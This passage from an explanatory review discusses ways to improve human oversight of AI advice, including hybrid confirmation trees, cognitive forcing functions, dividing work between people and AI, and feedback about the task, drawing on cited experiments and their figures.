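When people can't tell good advice from bad, another option is not to show them any. In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen either answer breaks the tie. This is in effect a majority vote of two people and an AI, but it often requires only one person.

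Berger and colleagues simulated the tree by combining unaided human judgments with AI answers from the ten datasets described earlier. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It requires more human work, because it needed a tie-break in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for hotel reviews. Some of the gain may come from asking more people, since the comparison was with one advised person.

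Berger and colleagues attribute the tree's advantage mainly to people's poor discrimination between correct and incorrect advice. Their pooled figures suggest that it mostly overcomes people's reluctance to accept advice. In disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. That gives a discrimination (d′) of 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 for advised people, who accepted the AI's answers less than half as often. Using the earlier shares of disagreements, the gain over unaided people is:

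0.21 × 0.71 − 0.13 × 0.53 = 0.08

Always copying the AI would also have gained about 8 points. The tree beat the AI on some datasets but seems to have roughly matched it on average.

The tree is also a poor way to catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people without it. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody else looks at the case.

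Nor would the tree keep its advantage with a much stronger AI. If everyone's errors are unrelated and both people are right with probability pH, the tree beats an AI that is right with probability pA only when:

(pH / (1 − pH))² > pA / (1 − pA)

When people are right 69% of the time, the tree beats the AI alone only if the AI is right less than 83% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the tree would score only 88%. This limit rises if the second person, who breaks ties, is more expert. When the first person was among the least accurate third, the tree beat advice by 17 points with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third, but did one point worse than advice with a tie-breaker from the least accurate third.

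### Judging first and being made to reflect

Interface designers can also try to make people examine advice more carefully by adding *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick acceptance. For example, an interface can require people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or must name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

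In the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these features reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. But people tended to prefer and trust the designs that helped them less, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing features did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

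Reducing overreliance does not necessarily raise accuracy. In most of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people judged first, and they then rejected two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. In the 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, those who judged before seeing the AI's opinion scored slightly lower than those who saw it first. Judging first may therefore make people more reluctant to accept advice without making them much better at telling when it is wrong.

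That trade-off could still suit an overseer for whom a missed error is much worse than a false alarm. Asking the overseer to think more takes time and can be frustrating, and with a much stronger AI it helps only if the overseer can still form a useful opinion alone. Making the answer easier to check may matter more. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

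### Giving people different evidence or different work

None of these methods can create information that both the person and the AI lack. Kohli weighted the votes of nine language models by each model's accuracy, but this raised the panel's score only to 72.2%, from 72.0% with a simple majority vote. Where redundancy is the problem, the person needs evidence that the AI lacks. A reviewer might run the code instead of just reading it, or ask the user what they wanted.

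Collecting such evidence is slow and expensive, but of these remedies it is the most likely to keep working with a much stronger AI. It stops working if the AI gains access to the same evidence or learns to predict it. Jain and colleagues suggest that people will always be more accurate about human preferences, by definition. This is most plausible for a person's own preferences. Raters in the study by Shi and colleagues judged which of two replies another user had preferred, and were right on 46% of the test items, compared with 53% for Sonnet. They had not seen the earlier conversation, so they lacked evidence that might have given them an advantage.

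Dividing the task can also reduce overlap, because the person and the AI no longer do the same work. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that groups of people often outperform individuals for this reason. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, division of labour was associated with both greater synergy (p = 0.031) and greater augmentation, but researchers may be more likely to divide tasks that are suited to division.

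A division of labour can also leave people with little to do. On the cultural questions in the study by Shi and colleagues, Gemini did nearly all the subtasks. On 58 test questions about bias and fairness, subtask delegation raised human accuracy from 37.9% to 72.4%, the same score Gemini achieved alone. Across all test items, people with subtask delegation scored 66.5%, a small but statistically significant lead over Gemini's 64.9%.

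How the work is divided also determines whether the method would still work with a stronger AI. People's share of the work shrinks as the AI improves if they handle the parts it is unsure about, but it need not shrink if they handle the parts for which only they have evidence.

### Feedback about the task

The obvious remedy for poor matching is to teach people how much weight to give each cue. Karelaia and Hogarth compared three kinds of feedback in lens model studies. *Outcome feedback* tells people the right answer after each case, *cognitive feedback* describes how they have been weighting the cues, and *task information* describes how the cues relate to the criterion.

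Results from before and after practice were available for 163 tasks, with an average of about 100 practice cases. The product of matching and consistency rose by 0.20 on average. It rose more when people received task information, after controlling for their starting level and other features of the task. There was no sign that outcome or cognitive feedback helped. The raw difference was modest, since the product rose by 0.35 with task information and by 0.28 with no feedback, and those groups started from different levels.

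People learn little from outcomes in complicated tasks because each outcome depends on both their rule and luck. A reviewer who accepts a well-documented answer and then learns that it was wrong can't tell whether documents deserve less weight or the case was unlucky. Earlier research cited by Karelaia and Hogarth found that outcome feedback helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but can hinder learning when the task is uncertain.

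This is compatible with Li and Steyvers's coloured-dots experiment, in which people who were told the right answer after every trial made good use of an AI's confidence. They had only one simple relationship to learn. An overseer may be able to learn from outcomes alone that an AI's confident answers are usually right, but not how to weigh ten features of a research report.

For overseers, task information could be a short report based on a sample of answers that experts have checked. It could show how often the AI is right on each topic and at each level of confidence, and which visible features of an answer predict errors. It should also show how often the AI's verdict and the supporting documents mislead in the same cases. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because a reviewer could not learn from it to follow the AI on history but not on medicine. The radiologists in the experiment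 by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues also seem to have counted shared evidence twice even though they knew their AI's accuracy.

The closest test of such a report is an experiment by Seong and Bisantz, in which information about an automated aid helped people identify aircraft. That task has known answers, but for an overseer's report, experts would have to establish whether each answer in the sample was correct, and do so again whenever developers retrain the model. If the AI became much stronger than its overseers, the main advice in an accurate report would be to follow the AI's verdict except in a few known areas of weakness. Those areas would also become harder to find because, as Jain and colleagues point out, reliable expert answers will be more difficult to collect as AI improves.
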